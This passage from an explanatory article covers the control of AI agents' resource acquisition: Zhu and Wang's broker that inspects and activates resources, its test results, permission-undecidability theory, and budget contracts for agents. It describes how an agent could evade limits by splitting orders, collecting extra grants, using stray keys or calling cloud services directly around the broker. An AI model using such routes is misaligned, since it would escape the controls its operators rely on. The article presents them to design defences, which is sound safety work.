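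Downward closure lets the company delete a machine or cancel a credential in an emergency without first checking whether the agent's remaining resources would break a rule. It also stops an agent from evading a rule by splitting an order. If the rules forbid two workers, they forbid every collection that includes two workers, so the broker refuses the second worker however the agent arranges its requests.

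The condition also leaves out some sensible safety rules, such as one that lets an agent keep a public server only while a monitoring program is running. The broker could instead check for the monitoring program each time the agent uses the server. Zhu and Wang use a separate check for what an agent needs to finish its task.

#### When a new grant would reset the count

Each envelope belongs to a grant, a signed authorisation for a task. Suppose a grant allows one active worker and the agent obtains a second grant with the same terms. If the broker counted workers separately for each grant, the agent could have two active workers, and every further grant would allow one more.

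The broker therefore pools all current grants that have the same issuer, ultimate controller and version of the company's policy. The pool has room for only one worker, so the broker refuses a second, whichever grant the agent uses. Before a new version of the policy takes effect, the broker cuts off everything the agent holds under the old one.

Pooling works only if the broker can tell that several account names belong to the same controller. If it can't, it refuses the request. The pool covers a single issuer, so an agent granted one worker by each of two departments could still end up with two.

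Stripe explains that the "global" spending limit in Stripe Projects applies to each provider separately rather than to their pooled total, so a limit of $100 lets an agent spend $300 across three providers. Across 49 providers, a $50 limit allows $2,450 a month. To cap the total, a user has to set a separate limit for every provider and make sure the limits add up to the intended amount.

Refunding an order doesn't free its place in the pool either. The broker records payment, delivery and permission to use a resource separately, so an order can be refunded while its credential is still active. The broker frees the place only when it has cut off the credential or has proof from the provider that nobody can use it. Deleting a local copy of the credential isn't enough. When a user removes a service from Stripe Projects, for example, the tool shuts down the resource but leaves in place any credentials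 it had already written to the user's files.

### How the design performed in tests

Zhu and Wang built a working version and tested it on 60 simulated acquisitions, using harmless stand-ins for real credentials. The cases covered paid services, API allowances, computing environments, credentials and new agents. Each group had four benign cases and eight unsafe ones, such as a delivery with more power than the order described or a second delivery after a retry.

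The system accepted all 20 benign cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. It rejected 25 at activation, 5 at delivery and 10 when the agent tried to use the resource. A separate checker that shared none of the system's decision code reached the same decision in all 60 cases. It also detected all 89 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately altered.

Zhu and Wang ran the same 60 cases through six simpler checks, including one that looked only at the amount of money. Each check accepted all 60, including the 40 unsafe ones. They had designed the cases to look correct under these checks, so the result illustrates their argument but doesn't show how often real payment or budget systems fail.

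Another test used real Docker containers and parts of two coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Zhu and Wang ran one benign case and eight unsafe ones with each tool. Both benign cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised request to start a container. The broker refused six of the unsafe cases before creating anything. In the other ten, it created a container and then blocked the unauthorised start, for instance because someone had changed the container's settings after the inspection.

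The Docker test shows that the broker can hold back a real resource while inspecting it. But the requests came from a script rather than a language model, and the containers had no network access. Zhu and Wang launched no cloud machines, so they haven't tested the harder case of a virtual machine with a cloud role.

The same people wrote both the rules and the test cases. Their tests can reveal mistakes in the program and show that its parts work together, but they can't show how it would handle a trick nobody had thought of. Even if the 40 unsafe cases had been picked at random from real use, rejecting all of them would be compatible with a failure rate of about 7%. The actual cases weren't a random sample, so they don't support even that estimate.

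Finally, Zhu and Wang looked at where a broker could get the information it needs. They checked 32 items from five public sources for 39 pieces of information each. Four of the sources were protocols for agents' payments, shopping, communication or tool use. The information was missing in 1,230 of the 1,248 checks. No single source supplied everything, and neither did the combined items for any one kind of resource.

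The audit mainly shows how much a company would have to collect or build for itself. It doesn't show that the protocols are badly designed, because Zhu and Wang drew up the list of 39 themselves, and some of the information, such as what else the agent currently holds, has to come from the broker.

### What the broker must see and know

Zhu and Wang also prove that their design has eight safety properties. For example, an agent can't use a resource before activation, and a crash or retry can't activate the same delivery twice. The proofs rest on 11 assumptions, and two of them look especially hard to meet in a cloud account.

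The first is that every acquisition and every protected action goes through the broker. An agent that finds a working key in a file can bypass the broker. Zhu and Wang do not cover setups with general shell commands, direct network access or the Docker socket. A company would have to block those routes or prevent them from reaching a provider.

The agent's own machines can also bypass the broker by using their roles to call AWS directly. To keep the guarantee, the company would have to send those calls through the broker too, or activate only machines without a role. Zhu and Wang also require the service that carries out an action to accept the action and use up a single-use permit in one step. If the broker checks first and then sends an ordinary request, the agent's permissions might change between the two steps.

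The other difficult assumption is that the broker can learn from the provider what a resource is able to do. AWS can report a machine's role and policies, but these show only its permissions. Its authority may go further if, for example, it can act through a CloudFormation stack that has a stronger role. A broker that treated every indirect route as dangerous would be safer, but it might reject machines that are harmless in practice.

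If the provider's answer omits something important and the broker has no safe upper limit for it, the design leaves the resource inactive. This protects the company when information is missing, but not when the provider's answer is wrong or the person who wrote the broker's rules overlooked an important power.

### Why no program can check every system

Predicting an agent's authority is difficult partly for mathematical reasons. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might access. Commands can add or delete permissions and create new rows and columns. For example, a command might allow the owner of a file to let someone else read it.

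They then asked whether any sequence of commands could give someone a particular permission they didn't have before. They proved that no program can answer this correctly for every system and every starting table.

The proof uses Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of computers that read and write symbols on a tape of cells, following fixed instructions. Mathematicians already knew that no program can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach a chosen final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to turn any Turing machine into a permission system. Each cell becomes a row in the table, and permissions record the symbol in the cell and the current state of the machine. Each step of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine reaches a new cell, a command creates a new row.

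In this system, the permission that stands for the final state appears only if the Turing machine reaches that state. A program that could always determine whether a given permission can appear could therefore also determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

The proof relies on a table that can grow forever. Real systems, including cloud accounts with fixed quotas, are limited in size, so a program could in principle check every possibility. But Harrison and colleagues also proved that the problem stays very hard even when commands can't create anything, so a quota on how many machines an agent can create doesn't make it easy to work out what powers the agent might gain.

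The question is easier to answer for some restricted systems. Harrison and colleagues gave a method for systems in which each command makes only one change to the table, though they considered such systems unrealistic. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected a faulty assumption in a proof about this case. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system in 1976 for which the time needed to find the answer grows in proportion to the system's size.

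Zhu and Wang restrict the problem too. Their broker accepts only known kinds of orders, and its rules must always produce an answer. It starts from a permitted state and refuses any activation that would lead to a forbidden one. The agent therefore can't reach a forbidden state one step at a time, and the broker doesn't have to predict everything the agent might do later. But an agent can't use a new kind of service until someone has described it to the broker.

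### Contracts that limit numbers

Other researchers have focused on how much agents use. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes giving each agent a contract that limits its tokens (the units of text a language model processes), calls to outside services, computing time and spending. It cites two agents that got stuck asking each other for clarification for 11 days, which left their owners with a $47,000 bill.

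An agent with a contract can give helpers part of its budget, but the helpers' budgets can't total more than its own, as with the space banks in KeyKOS.

Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics with a team of three agents, and the budgets never added up to more than the total. One agent still used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000. The system can count a call's tokens only after the call ends, so it can stop the next call but not the one that exceeds the budget. Virtual machines are easier to limit because a broker can check how many vCPUs an order includes before sending it.

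In another test, agents wrote code for 70 programming problems. Those with contracts used 90% fewer tokens and solved 37 problems, compared with 42 for those without. The difference in problems solved wasn't statistically significant, but a test this small could easily miss a real loss in quality.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proposes a way for agents to pass budgets to one another without exceeding the total, even if a network failure cuts some agents off. According to the paper, an earlier project called Token Budgets showed that a plain number is a poor way to represent a budget, because a program can copy it and spend it twice.

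A contract could catch the four free workers if it limited the number of workers and counted all four names together. It would be less useful for the $20 machine. Ye and Tan's contracts also list the tools an agent may use, so a company could forbid ordering machines altogether. But if the contract allows it, none of the numerical limits depends on which role the machine has.

Numerical limits are much simpler to introduce, and they may be enough for an agent that can't obtain new credentials and whose machines have no roles. The inspection that Zhu and Wang propose is more useful for an agent that opens accounts or starts machines with their own identities. Such an agent could gain control of the whole account through a single delivery of resources that stays within budget.
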